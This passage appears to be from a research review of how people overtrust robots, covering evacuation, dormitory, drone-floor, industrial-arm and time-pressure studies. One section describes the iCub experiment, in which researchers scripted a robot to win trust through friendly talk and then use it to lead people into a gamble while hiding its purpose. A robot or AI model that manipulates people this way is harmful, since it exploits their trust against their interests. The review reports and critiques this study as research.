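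Booth and colleagues count every case in which the robot got into the building as overtrust. That is too broad for this report, where overtrust requires a mistaken belief about the danger. Harvard SEAS's *automaton we trust*, the engineering school's account of the study, mentions a student who admitted she let the robot in to make a Snapchat video. She may have had no opinion about its reliability. The same account reports that only one person considered whether the robot had permission to enter, which suggests that many people failed to weigh the risk rather than misjudged it.

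The experiment also doesn't show that people are laxer with robots than with other people, because no human stranger asked to come in. Booth and colleagues cite a report from the US aviation regulator in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. That was in 1999, when airport security was less strict, but it suggests that a person can get through a door at least as easily as a robot carrying cookies.

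### A robot that wins trust and then uses it

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had the humanoid robot iCub use the methods of social engineers, people who manipulate others to get information or access. The robot first asked participants for private information during a friendly conversation, and people disclosed some. It then offered to help them find five eggs hidden in the room. They had 20 minutes and would win €7.50 if they found them all. Whenever they touched the robot's torso, it gave them a reliable hint, first by pointing and then with spoken clues.

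The robot then tried to use the trust it had won to get people to gamble. It told those who had found all five eggs that there was a sixth. Finding it would double their prize to €15, but if they looked and failed, they would lose everything. All of them took the gamble.

People were gambling real money, but the bet was not obviously foolish. As in the trust fall, it pays off on average if the chance of success is above one half, and the robot's good help so far gave people reason to be optimistic. In a later version of the game, 7 of the 15 people who gambled found the extra egg. On average, those who gambled left with €7.00, compared with the €7.50 they could have kept, so the bet was close to fair.

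The study did not test the same offer from a person, a screen or a robot that had not first helped the participants. So it is unclear whether they accepted because they had come to trust iCub or because people who have just won a small prize in a game like to keep playing.

The later version gives some reason to favor the second explanation. In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) made the robot malfunction during the same game. Its voice became distorted, it stopped abruptly while pointing, and it replaced one spoken hint with noise, though the correct text stayed on a screen. Finally, it slumped over with a loud electrical sound and restarted. Only 15 of the 63 people in the analysis found all five eggs, but all 15 gambled.

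The faults had no significant effect on trust overall, contrary to what the researchers expected. Yet people went back to the robot for another hint less often than in the original game. This is roughly the opposite of what happened in the Hertfordshire house, where opinions fell and behaviour stayed the same. But the comparison is weak, because the people in the original game had taken part in an earlier study and were younger on average. They also found the first egg faster, a difference that appeared before most of the faults had occurred. And only 22 of the 63 people with the faulty robot noticed all four faults, even though one was a staged crash, because they were busy looking for eggs.

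iCub deceived people about why it was being friendly, but it never gave them a false hint. They also had no chance to discover its purpose before it proposed the gamble. The experiment shows that people can go along with a robot whose motives they don't know. Whether they would still comply after catching it in a lie is a separate question, which neither treasure hunt tested.

People are sometimes suspicious of robots. In *Too good to be true* (2024), robots and a man in his twenties offered free cookies to people at the University of Canterbury, in some cases with $2 as well. People rejected free gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions. With iCub, people could lose their prize, and this obvious catch may have made its offer less suspicious than one with no catch.

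### Random advice about drone strikes

In two experiments that Colin Holbrook and colleagues published in 2024, participants looked at aerial images and decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds before choosing whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases, which made their decisions substantially less accurate.

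One experiment compared a physical robot with the same robot on a screen and found no difference in how much people trusted its advice. This conflicts with the result about throwing away books. Perhaps physical presence matters more when refusing is socially awkward than when someone is trying to get an answer right. The other experiment used only virtual robots, and the most human-like one was slightly more persuasive than the least human-like one.

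Participants in the drone experiments knew that nobody would really die. The images were also hard to judge, and it is sensible to give weight to a second opinion when unsure. But participants treated the robot as a source of information when its answers were no better than chance, and they became more confident when it agreed with them and less confident when it disagreed. If they had changed their answers only to be polite, their confidence should not have followed the robot's opinion so closely. This makes the drone experiments better evidence of overtrust than the dormitory or treasure hunt experiments, even though the danger was imaginary. They don't show that people ignore a robot's bad record, however, because participants never saw one.

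### Errors that do put people off

Visible errors can quickly damage trust in a physical robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average trust was 65.3 before they worked with the robot, rose to 76.5 after it delivered bricks successfully, and fell to 57.0 when it then failed. In a second task, counting the remaining bricks, the robot's failure lowered trust from 74.2 to 54.1.

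The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust partly recovered afterwards, to 65.6 in the first task and 61.8 in the second. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Agreement that the robot met the needs of the task had fallen from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery, much more than overall trust did.

Trust in machines that aren't robots can fall in the same way. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated decision aid less after it made an error, unless it explained the error. In the Georgia Tech mazes, many people stopped using the robot after it guided them badly.

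But a physical robot can also make mistakes without losing people's trust. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) asked people to assemble a toy racing car with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot. In the faulty versions, Baxter failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions for the first steps, or did both. People rated the faulty Baxter about as trustworthy and competent as one that made no mistakes. The toy was simple, so they may have been able to correct the errors easily.

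### Why trust can fall while compliance does not

The risk calculation from the trust fall, loss times probability, helps explain the Hertfordshire result. Suppose someone will accept a risk of 3 and thinks throwing away a stranger's letters would mean a loss of at most 1 for them. Even if they are certain the robot is wrong, the risk is only 1, so they throw the letters away, however badly a fault has damaged their opinion of the robot.

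If the possible loss is 12, their opinion matters, because raising the probability of an error from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the risk from 2.4 to 4.8, and they should then refuse. This fits what happened in the house, where the robot's faults made little difference to compliance but people hesitated over things they could not undo. It also fits the mazes, where a bad guide could cost participants their bonus. It would be useful to have the faulty home robot request something that could cost the visitor real money, and see whether its faults then reduced compliance.

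The fault must also be relevant to the request. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) uses videos to compare several kinds of failure. In a slip, the robot attempts the right task but fails mechanically, such as by pushing a bottle instead of picking it up. In a lapse, it freezes. In a mistake, it does the wrong task, such as putting a stapler in the bin instead of the bottle. A robot that makes this mistake is unreliable about what belongs in the bin, but one with a stuck gripper may still identify the right object. iCub's faults were all mechanical, because the researchers thought people might mistake a reasoning error for a harder clue. A player could therefore think that the robot was breaking down and still expect it to be right about where the eggs were.

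People may also comply for reasons unrelated to the robot's reliability. In *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024), 46 people watched videos of robots giving instructions and said whether they would comply and why. Their reasons included the robot's broad shoulders, smooth movements and cute appearance. Some drew on films and other media, or invented a background for the situation. The researchers point out that the Georgia Tech team had asked people directly whether following the robot meant they trusted it, which may have suggested the answer and hidden reasons like these.

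The answers also depended heavily on the request. When a robot with a human-like upper body told people to follow it out during a fire alarm, 93% said they would. When the same robot asked for their driving licence or other identification, only 25% said they would hand it over. Because the robot was the same in both cases, people must have been judging the request, which a questionnaire about the robot alone would miss. These are predictions about an imagined encounter, though, and people may behave differently with a real robot.

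## Will people cross a forbidden floor to save time near a flying robot?

The people in the evacuations, dormitories and treasure hunts may have trusted a robot too much by complying with it. People can also overtrust a robot while disobeying it, for instance by walking through its space because they expect it to avoid them. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would stay out of floor space reserved for a robot. Twenty students fetched toy bricks in a room with a flying drone, while a headset showed them where they could walk. Five of them crossed squares that the instructions had told them not to enter.

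Chang and colleagues conclude that people working close to robots "appear willing to sacrifice some amount of safety to achieve increased efficiency". That would make the crossings an accepted risk. But they also attribute the crossings to over-trust, which is a different explanation, because people who underestimate a danger don't think they are sacrificing much safety. Some participants' remarks suggest a third explanation, that they thought the display had broken.

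### A painted line that moves

Chang and colleagues consider fences and automatic stops effective but slow and frustrating. They also note that research on drones near people tends to assume the drone should give way. They built a system, FENCES, in which the person has to give way instead.

Participants wore a HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays images on the wearer's view of the real room. It displayed a three-by-five grid of squares on the floor, each 1.5 metres wide. Blue squares were assigned to the participant, red squares to the drone, and yellow squares to neither. A numbered sign hung in the air above each of eight parts bins. To request access to a bin, participants selected its sign with a tapping gesture, and the system then turned a path of squares blue.

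The display works like a painted safety line on a factory floor, except that the line can move. It gives people more information than paint does, but it also can't physically stop anyone. Similar displays may reach real workplaces, since Amazon already has a patent on an augmented-reality display for warehouse workers.

The drone, a four-rotor Parrot Bebop 2, flew by itself from bin to bin as if it were checking stock. The researchers had fixed its destinations and the colour patterns in advance, and the system moved on to the next pattern once the person and the drone were in the right places. The drone still seemed to negotiate with the participants over the floor, and some talked about it as if it were making choices. One described having to wait for it to realise that it didn't need a square.

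All the participants studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 70% were men. They had to build a small model from a booklet of instructions, collecting the bricks from the bins in a strict order. The researchers gave them written instructions to walk only on blue squares and explained what the colours meant, but not why a particular square was open or closed. An experimenter stayed in the room behind protective netting, but no netting separated the participants from the drone.

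Ten people worked in a "shared space" version, in which the drone kept flying while they were on the floor and the colours kept people and drone in different areas. The task took them about 15 minutes. The other ten took turns with the drone. They had to stay at their table while it made its rounds, and when they went to fetch a part, it hovered at its base at the far end of the grid. The waiting doubled the task time to about 30 minutes.

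It is therefore obvious why part of the floor is red when the drone is flying a few metres away, but the colours look arbitrary when it is hovering at its base. Chang and colleagues predicted that the turn-taking group would feel safer and break the rule more often than people working near the flying drone, because they would trust what they could see over what the headset showed.

### The landing and the trap

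About 60% of the way through, the drone landed on the work floor. The researchers intended this to tempt the shared-space group to break the rule by making the floor look less dangerous and a direct walk back to the table more attractive. In the turn-taking group, the landing also gave the experimenter a chance to change the battery. Only one person took a more direct way back, and that person also cut corners on other roundabout routes.

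The second temptation was much stronger. When participants asked for Bin 4, the system showed them a blue path to it as usual, but the path disappeared once they arrived. Only the squares along the north edge of the grid stayed blue, and the participants' table was at the south end. The path back reappeared after 60 seconds, but nobody had told participants that it would, and the headset showed no countdown.

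Five of the 20 walked back across the forbidden squares, including the person who had cut corners earlier.

| | Shared space (10 people) | Turn-taking (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone was during the trap | Hovering beside Bin 1 | Hovering at its base |
| Crossed forbidden squares | 2 | 3 |
| Average distance from the drone | 3.7 m | 4.4 m |
| "I felt safe throughout" (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
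| "I thought the robot was fair" (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| "Very responsive to my requests" (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Nobody seems to have crossed by accident. In a survey afterwards, two people from the shared-space group and three from the turn-taking group agreed that they had deviated from the given path, matching the number who crossed in each group. The other 15 strongly disagreed. In the terms used in workplace safety guidance, the crossings were therefore violations rather than errors. But people can knowingly break a rule without believing that they are in danger, and all 20 participants agreed that they had felt safe throughout, 14 of them strongly.

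Eleven of the 20 people who did not cross became impatient or assumed that something had gone wrong, and selected the sign for their table in the hope of getting a path. Seven thought about requesting a different bin, or Bin 4 again, so that the system would produce a new route. Two considered walking around the outside of the grid, which would have kept them off the forbidden floor but defeated the purpose of the colours. Chang and colleagues describe four people as trusting the system to give them a path eventually and waiting for it.

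### Why they crossed

One person in the shared-space group gave a reason that had little to do with the drone: "It seemed like there was a glitch so I broke the rule". This suspicion was reasonable, because the system had always provided a way back until then and had now removed the path without explanation. The experiment also had some real technical problems. The motion-capture cameras had difficulty tracking two participants, so an experimenter had to move the system on by hand, and the tapping gesture did not always work. Seven participants blamed the software for the missing path, while nine thought the drone was claiming the area.

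People who think the display is broken have no reason to treat a red square as a warning. They may still be taking a risk, because a broken display would not warn them about a real danger either. But they are not knowingly accepting a danger to save time. If they made a mistake, it was assuming that a floor with no reliable markings was safe to cross.

One person in the turn-taking group relied on their eyes, saying "I can see that it's safe". Chang and colleagues interpret this as a high degree of trust in the robot's consistency. Some of that trust was justified, because the drone had never flown its rounds while this person was fetching a part. But the floor had suddenly turned red, which might have meant that the drone was about to do something different. Of the explanations participants gave, this one makes the strongest case for overtrust, because the person relied on the drone's past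 behaviour over a display meant to announce changes in that behaviour.

Another turn-taking remark is harder to classify. The participant claimed to be faster than the drone and planned to "get out of dodge before it could get there". This could be an accepted risk, since the participant recognised that the drone might come, or overtrust, if they underestimated how fast a drone can fly. But "get out of Dodge" usually means to leave somewhere dangerous. Someone who sees the floor turn red all around them, and thinks the robot is claiming it, might decide that leaving quickly is safest.

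The room's layout makes this more plausible. The squares that stayed blue were at the north end, where the drone had its base. Participants in the turn-taking group had to stay at that end to obey the display, so they may have felt safer disobeying it and walking away from the drone.

These remarks cover at most three of the five people who crossed, so the others' reasons are unknown. Chang and colleagues say that all five trusted the robot to carry on as before but distrusted the floor colours. The distinction is useful, but it fits badly with the paper's claim that "over-trust in the system" led to non-compliance, because the colours were part of the system. People who trusted all of it would have stayed on the blue squares and waited.

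One participant who trusted both the drone and the display said, "I trusted the robot to stay in its red areas", which is a good reason to keep off those areas. In this room, trusting the display made people safer, provided that it was right. The problem was that some people trusted the drone but not the display.

### Did they sacrifice safety for efficiency?

The remark that best supports the researchers' conclusion came from a person in the shared-space group, who thought the system sacrificed efficiency to be very safe and would "be comfortable with less safety if possible". Another remark from the same group described the system as "overly safe" and not involving enough risk. Both remarks show a willingness to give up some safety, which none of the explanations for crossing clearly showed.

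But these were opinions about how the system should work, and the paper does not report whether anyone who voiced them crossed. People can want a precaution relaxed because it seems excessive and still follow it, just as a driver may keep to a speed limit they think is too low.

There is other evidence that participants cared about efficiency. When an interviewer asked whether anything about the process had been inefficient, 17 of the 20 named something. One turn-taking participant tried to collect bricks from several bins on one trip, against the instructions, and some people tried to guess where the next path would start and waited there. Crossing the floor also had the obvious benefit of getting people back to the table sooner.

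However, the interviewer's question encouraged complaints. Also, only five people crossed, so at least 12 of the 17 who found the system inefficient stayed on the blue squares. Wanting to save time was clearly not enough to make people cross, though it may have been necessary.

The researchers would have needed to vary how much time crossing saved to find out whether people crossed to save time. Every participant faced the same 60-second wait, and no comparison group had a way back that stayed open or returned at once. The paper describes no deadline or bonus for finishing quickly. Participants also did not know that the path would come back after a minute, or at all.

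Four participants said they would have liked a countdown, which would also have helped to show whether people crossed because they suspected a fault or because they were knowingly taking a risk to save time. If the display had read "40 seconds", people would have had no reason to suspect a fault, but they could still have saved 40 seconds by crossing.

The crossers also probably did not think they were giving up much safety, since they all reported feeling safe. The real chance of a collision was probably very small too, because the drone hovered in one place for the whole scripted minute. Crossing may therefore have been a reasonable bet, like leaning back towards a reliable partner in the trust fall, but the participants had not seen the script and could not have known that the drone would stay where it was. In a real warehouse, a red floor would more often mean that a robot was on its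 way, so a habit of ignoring it could be dangerous.

The colours were an imperfect guide to danger. Yellow squares belonged to nobody, but the instructions put them off limits too. A participant in the shared-space group complained that the system "still made me go around" a yellow area. If a rule forbids floor that looks safe, people have less reason to think the rest of the forbidden floor is dangerous.

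### What about being close to the robot?

Crossing was slightly less common in the group that worked closer to the drone, though Chang and colleagues describe the rates in the two groups as similar. The results therefore do not support the claim that closeness makes people careless. The researchers' conclusion is about "humans working in close proximity to robots", but they don't argue that closeness caused the crossings.

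The results don't show that closeness has no effect, either. With two people crossing in one group of ten, eight would have had to cross in the other for a standard test to find a difference. The groups also differed in more than distance. The turn-taking group waited longer overall, had a more predictable drone and knew less about why the floor was coloured. Some of these differences might encourage crossing and others might discourage it, so their effects could cancel out.

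The difference in distance wasn't very large either. The shared-space group were on average 3.7 metres from the drone, compared with 4.4 for the turn-taking group. These averages cover the whole task, so we can't tell from them how far away the drone was when people decided whether to cross. In the trap, the turn-taking group were at the same end of the room as the drone's base, so they may have been quite near it.

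Being closer to the drone did not make people feel less safe. In each group, three people rated their safety 4 out of 5 and seven rated it 5, which contradicted the prediction that turn-taking would feel safer. Chang and colleagues found the high ratings surprising, since nobody had told the participants how reliable the drone was. But the participants gave their ratings after the task, when nothing bad had happened, and they had worked in a university laboratory with an experimenter watching. Like some of the volunteers in the Georgia Tech corridor, they may have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm.

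The same ratings make it hard to attribute the crossings to a feeling of safety. If everyone felt safe and only a quarter crossed, something else must have separated those who crossed from those who didn't. Chang and colleagues found no significant link between what people thought had happened to the path and what they did, but with only five crossers, the study could have missed one.

Chang and colleagues also suggest that people may be willing to sacrifice safety for a perception of fairness, because the shared-space group rated the robot as fairer. This goes beyond the evidence, since the participants did not choose which group to join. The ratings show that people resent a robot that makes them wait, but they don't show what people would risk to avoid waiting.

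### Looking at the drone less

The experiment also provides evidence about complacency, the failure to check an automated system often enough. The researchers counted how often each participant looked for the drone while on the grid, and those who considered it more intelligent looked less often. Four participants chose to build their models with their backs to the grid and the drone, although the experimenter had briefed them on the other side of the table.

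Chang and colleagues present the first result as partly good news because keeping track of a robot takes mental effort, and they suggest that making a robot seem more intelligent could spare workers some of it. But workers who stop watching a robot that only seems intelligent are complacent, and the drone in this experiment was following a script. Chang and colleagues appear to recognise the problem, because they also recommend briefing people on a robot's limitations so that they don't overestimate it.

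The participants' lack of attention may not have been a mistake, though. The display was supposed to keep track of the drone for them, and someone who stays on the blue squares has less need to look up. Not looking is most worrying in a person who also ignores the colours, because they then have no protection. The paper does not report whether the people who crossed were also the ones who rarely looked.

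### What the experiment establishes, and what came after

The firmest result is that clear instructions and a coloured floor did not keep everyone out of the robot's space, even though all the participants had agreed to the task, had used the system for some time and had an experimenter in the room. When the system stopped making sense to them, a sizeable minority deliberately overrode it. With so few participants, the true share could be from about 9% to 49%, and students building toy models may be more or less careful than warehouse workers. But even 9% would be too high for a system with no other protection against collisions.

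People obeyed the colours on nearly every ordinary trip, including long detours, and the landing changed the behaviour of only one of them. Chang and colleagues count their results as support for the prediction that longer and less direct routes lead to more violations, but most of that support comes from the trap, which offered no permitted route. Most participants walked around the robot without complaint until the system left them stranded, so a designer who read only the headline figure of 25% might wrongly conclude that people can't be bothered to take a detour.

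No one appears to have repeated the experiment, either with more people or with different waiting times. Luebbers's doctoral thesis, *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), includes the study, but it covers the same 20 people, with the same results and the same conclusion about efficiency, so it is not a replication. The thesis leaves out the landing and the participant who cut corners, the only reported case of someone breaking the rule outside the trap.

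Two of the original researchers, Chang and Hayes, were more cautious in a later review, *A Survey of Augmented Reality for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2024). They cite the experiment as evidence that visual displays alone are not enough to make people comply with a robot's instructions, but do not repeat the claim that people sacrifice safety for efficiency. The narrower claim is better supported because it requires only that some people crossed, whatever their reasons. They also suggest studying what would happen if a robot-driven team used augmented reality to direct the people in it.

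Eleven of the 20 participants wanted to know more about the drone's intentions and priorities, but Chang and colleagues say they don't know whether this information would make people more obedient or just more confident in choosing their own routes. In an experiment by Tabrez and colleagues, described by Chang and Hayes and in Luebbers's thesis, people searched an area with robots. Participants trusted the guidance most and performed best when the display recommended an action and showed some of the reasoning behind it, but this combination also made them act more independently. That independence can help in a search, but it might lead to more crossings on a floor where people need to stay out of the robot's way.

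Other groups have studied related problems but haven't tested the same thing. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that people got better at predicting a robot's behaviour and spotting hazards when a phone displayed its planned route and safety zones, but people who understand a safety zone may still enter it. Some evidence also suggests that people who work in dangerous places give robots plenty of room without being told to. *Understanding human-robot proxemic norms in construction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that construction practitioners in a virtual building site kept a larger distance when passing a robot than when encountering a person.

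## Do time pressure and closeness make people less careful?

The drone experiment can't show whether hurry or closeness led anyone to cross the forbidden floor, but other researchers have varied one or the other. In traffic experiments, people in a hurry looked around much less. Time pressure made no difference in an experiment with an industrial arm, but the participants didn't feel more hurried, so it was a poor test. Being close to a robot tends to make people uneasy, and if it changes what they do, they usually keep back.

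### A heavy arm that moves the wrong way

Legler and Bullinger set up a mock assembly line in a model factory, where 48 people, mostly students, worked with a heavy KUKA industrial arm. In each cycle, the arm brought the participant part of a car's front axle and stopped. The participant left a marked safety zone, lowered the arm to a comfortable height by moving an open palm down, and attached eight strips of hook-and-loop tape to the part. They returned to the safety zone while the arm took the part away. After at least ten practice cycles, everyone did four rounds of five cycles.

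In two of the rounds, the arm malfunctioned in the first and third cycles. For about ten seconds it jerked in the opposite direction to the participant's palm, and it ended up too high for them to reach all the tapes. Without the participants' knowledge, experimenters were steering the arm and had designed the fault to be harmless. Participants had been told to stop work and return to the safety zone as soon as they noticed anything abnormal, and not to attach tapes while the arm was moving.

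Half the participants had a feedback system, in which lights on the arm turned orange during a fault and a wall display explained the fault in writing. The other half worked with the lights and display switched off.

Legler and Bullinger counted a participant as disregarding a fault if they began attaching tapes less than 8.5 seconds after the arm was ready. In rounds without faults, 95% of height adjustments took at least half a second, so someone who waited out a ten-second fault and then adjusted the height should have needed at least 10.5 seconds. The researchers set the cut-off two seconds lower because they were operating the arm by hand and could not make every fault last exactly ten seconds.

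The group without feedback ignored 47% of the faults in the first cycle and 42% in the third, while the group with feedback ignored 5% and 3%.

These figures may understate how often people broke the rules. A participant who started after nine seconds had probably also begun while the arm was moving, but was not counted as breaking them. The median time in the group without feedback was 9.6 seconds, so a cut-off of 10.5 seconds would have counted more than half of that group's times as violations. The measure also counts people as having handled the fault properly if they stood beside the jerking arm until it settled, although they should have gone back to the safety zone.

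### Did they miss the fault or dismiss it?

Legler and Bullinger interpret the disregarded faults as a sign of overtrust. They think participants noticed the malfunction but did not react because they did not expect the robot to be harmful. If so, they were like a commuter who puts an arm between the lift doors. But the participants may not have recognised that the robot was faulty.

There is good evidence that participants noticed something. They had no other task to distract them, and the arm was moving the opposite way to their hand. The fault evidently bothered both groups, based on ratings they gave every ten seconds of how good or bad they felt. In the cycles with a fault and no added time pressure, 54% of the sharpest drops in mood in the group without feedback, and 59% in the group with feedback, came while people were adjusting the arm's height. In the other cycles of the same round,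 the figures were 0% and 8%.

People can be annoyed that a robot arm won't obey them without concluding that it is broken. Participants controlled the arm with a hand gesture and may have thought they were doing it wrong. That would have been reasonable, since the real gesture system had sometimes failed in earlier studies because of how people held their hands. Someone who blames their own technique has no reason to retreat to a safety zone, and might instead give up on the adjustment and start on the tapes they can reach.

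The effect of the lights supports this explanation. Both groups believed that delay would cost them money, and a fault delayed both by about ten seconds, but nearly everyone who had the orange light waited. If most people had already recognised the danger and accepted it for the money, they would have learned nothing new from the light. Most of those who went ahead without it therefore probably did not know that the robot was malfunctioning, or did not know that the malfunction mattered.

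The lights also made it obvious that the rule about abnormal events applied, and people may be less willing to break a rule when an orange light shows that they are breaking it. The experiment can't separate this effect from a change in what people believed about the danger. Legler and Bullinger are not entirely consistent on this point. In their discussion, they argue that people perceived the faults, but in their conclusion they attribute the high trust of the group without feedback to "a lack of awareness".

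The trust ratings are also inconclusive. After practice, the two groups trusted the robot about equally, at 4.9 and 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Trust stayed high in the group without feedback, even after faults, but in the group with feedback it fell to 3.7 after the round with faults and no added time pressure. Legler and Bullinger had predicted that feedback would raise trust by making the robot more predictable. Feedback had no effect on trust when the robot worked properly and lowered it when the robot failed, which is when a well-calibrated person's trust should fall.

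It is less clear whether high trust caused people to disregard faults. In the group without feedback, people who trusted the robot more disregarded more faults, but the correlation was only 0.28 and, with 24 people, not statistically significant. In a further analysis, trust explained part of the effect of the lights in the round with time pressure, but not in the round without it. Participants rated their trust after each round, so some may have given the robot a high rating because they had ignored a fault and nothing bad had happened.

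### Why the time-pressure result is weak

To create time pressure, Legler and Bullinger showed participants a queue of parts on monitors. A new part joined the queue whenever a participant exceeded an allotted time. The arm's movements took 35 seconds of each cycle. For the rest of the cycle, the researchers allowed each participant their fastest time from the practice cycles, which averaged 26.8 seconds. They halved this allowance in the rounds with time pressure, which reduced the average for a whole cycle from 61.8 seconds to 48.4.

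Time pressure did not affect trust, and people disregarded faults about as often with it as without it. The trust data are evidence of no effect, since they were about five times as likely if time pressure made no difference as if it did.

But the participants don't seem to have felt the pressure. Their ratings of how hurried they were did not differ reliably between the rounds, and they did not assemble the parts any faster. Legler and Bullinger take the longer queue of parts as evidence that the manipulation worked, but this is weak evidence because halving the allowance makes the queue grow even if everyone works at the same speed. A typical cycle without a fault took 57.5 seconds, which was within the longer allowance but well over the shorter one. People may also see little point in hurrying to meet a target they are bound to miss.

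The other problem is that everyone was already under some time pressure. The researchers told all participants to minimise their assembly time because their pay would depend on it, and revealed only at the end that it did not. A cycle with a fault took 67.5 seconds on average, which exceeded even the longer allowance. The experiment therefore compared the same people with shorter and longer queues when they wanted to be fast in both cases.

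The study does not show whether time pressure contributed to participants disregarding faults. The promise of money for speed could have caused many of these lapses, or none. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that they paid a fixed amount and told to take their time. Legler and Bullinger acknowledge that participants probably did not expect to suffer for being slow, and that the result might differ in a real factory.

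### Time pressure that people can feel

Time pressure had much larger effects in *Over time and under pressure* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment in which 30 pedestrians crossed a road in front of self-driving cars and lorries. Those under time pressure decided about 47% faster than the others, crossed 30% faster and looked at the vehicle 91% less.

Not all of this was careless, since someone who walks faster spends less time in front of a lorry. Looking at the vehicle less is more worrying, because a person who hasn't looked can't know how far away it is. The researchers compared one group of people under time pressure with a different group who weren't, and with only 30 participants the percentages are rough. But a 91% drop in looking is probably large enough to reflect a real change. It suggests that hurried people may miss a danger rather than see it and accept it.

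Pooladvand and Hasanzadeh (2022), in *Neurophysiological evaluation of workers' decision dynamics under time pressure*, reached a similar conclusion about electrical work. Thirty-three students stood in a real lift bucket, wearing a headset that showed the top of a utility pole, and used an insulated stick to move three live power lines to a new pole. If they got too close to a line, they saw and heard a simulated electrical explosion. They first worked at their own pace, then had to finish ten seconds faster, once with no other task and once while doing a memory task with numbers. They could earn extra money by finishing on time.

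The researchers report that under time pressure and mental load, participants misperceived risks, relied too much on their protective equipment and made more risky decisions. If so, they misjudged the danger rather than deliberately trading safety for time. However, the overall performance score counted both explosions and missed deadlines as errors. People working at their own pace had no deadline to miss, so scores could get worse under time pressure even if people were no less safe. The memory task also makes it hard to tell how much of the overall result was due to hurry.

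Neither experiment involved a factory robot, but they show that a deadline can change how people behave near a simulated danger, at least if waiting means losing something they care about. This makes it more likely that how Legler and Bullinger applied the time pressure explains why they found no effect.

Legler and Bullinger had expected time pressure to increase trust, on the theory that people under strain rely more on automation. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. In the study, 54 people took turns with a robot arm to build a pyramid of blocks. If the pyramid collapsed, participants lost all the money they had earned in that session. They could take over from the robot at any step, but then earned nothing for that step. Trust in the robot rose when the task was most demanding.

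The researchers made the task harder mainly by changing what participants could see. In the easiest version, participants looked directly at the blocks, while in a harder one they had to rely on cameras. Every step had a time limit in all versions, so the result is about mental load and does not show what a tighter deadline would do.

### When the robot sets the pace

A robot can hurry people by moving faster. Story and colleagues tested this with 83 people, 40 from Cranfield University and 43 from a training centre and aircraft factory run by BAE Systems. Each participant worked with a UR5, a fairly small robot arm, on a simplified aircraft assembly task. The arm held each pipe in place until the participant pressed a button to release it, then fetched the next one while the participant fastened connectors to the first. Everyone did the task six times, with the arm moving at 150, 200 or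 250 millimetres per second. The highest speed was the limit in the safety guidance of the time.

Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 12.6 at the robot arm's lowest speed to 15.1 at its highest. Participants' ratings of how rushed they felt rose by 11 points, although the researchers had told them to work at whatever pace was comfortable. Some said they felt they had to keep up with the robot. A slightly faster arm therefore seems to have put more pressure on people than Legler and Bullinger's queue did.

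Trust did not change significantly with speed. The study didn't count risky acts, so it can't show whether feeling rushed made anyone less safe. Unexpectedly, participants were more frustrated at the lowest speed, and ten of them complained about it afterwards. More of them also lost interest in the task and began reading posters on the laboratory wall. Slowing a robot down gives people more time to get out of its way, but it may also make them pay less attention to it.

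*Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (2025), a review of experiments with robots designed to work beside people, also links stress to the robot's pace. In one of the experiments, stress was highest when the robot set its pace only to make people more productive. In others, people were less stressed when they could change the robot's speed. Stress doesn't necessarily make people careless, though, and might make a worker more watchful.

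Two experiments from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health measured how people felt about a faster robot and how they moved near it. In the first, *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), 56 people moved virtual blocks across a table while a virtual robot arm did the same from the other side. The researchers placed the blocks so that the person's arm and the robot's had to cross paths.

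| Joint speed of the arm | 60°/s | 120°/s | 180°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear (1 to 6) | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Surprise (1 to 6) | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 40.8 | 47.5 |

People were a little more afraid of the virtual arm when it moved faster, and their workload rose. Their trust fell very slightly at the highest speed. Story and colleagues may have found no effect on trust because the fastest speed in their study was the slowest in this experiment. People moved their hands just as fast when the arm sped up and took no longer over the task, so they were not noticeably more cautious. But they knew that the arm couldn't hit them, which gave them little reason to be. The researchers did not record whether anyone's hand passed through the arm, which would have been a more direct measure of care than hand speed.

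Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, used a virtual warehouse in the same laboratory. Participants walked to a shelf, picked up a box and loaded it onto a wheeled robot that travelled at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second. Both papers report 56 participants with the same average age, work experience and numbers of men and women, so they were almost certainly the same people, and the results should not count as two independent confirmations.

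The robot's speed mattered only when it took a curved path around the end of a shelf. At 1.5 metres per second, people's surprise averaged 1.72 out of 6 on the curved path and 1.28 on the straight one, probably because they could not see the robot as well on the curve. On the curved path, people trusted the robot most at the middle speed, and some found it less reliable and consistent when it went too slowly or too fast. People's average walking speed hardly changed.

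People's average distance from the robot was up to 2.4 metres for the slowest robot and up to 2.1 metres for the faster ones. The slowest robot could have been farther away because it lagged behind, rather than because people were more cautious around it. The virtual room was only about four metres wide, so people had little space to keep their distance.

### Does being closer change what people do?

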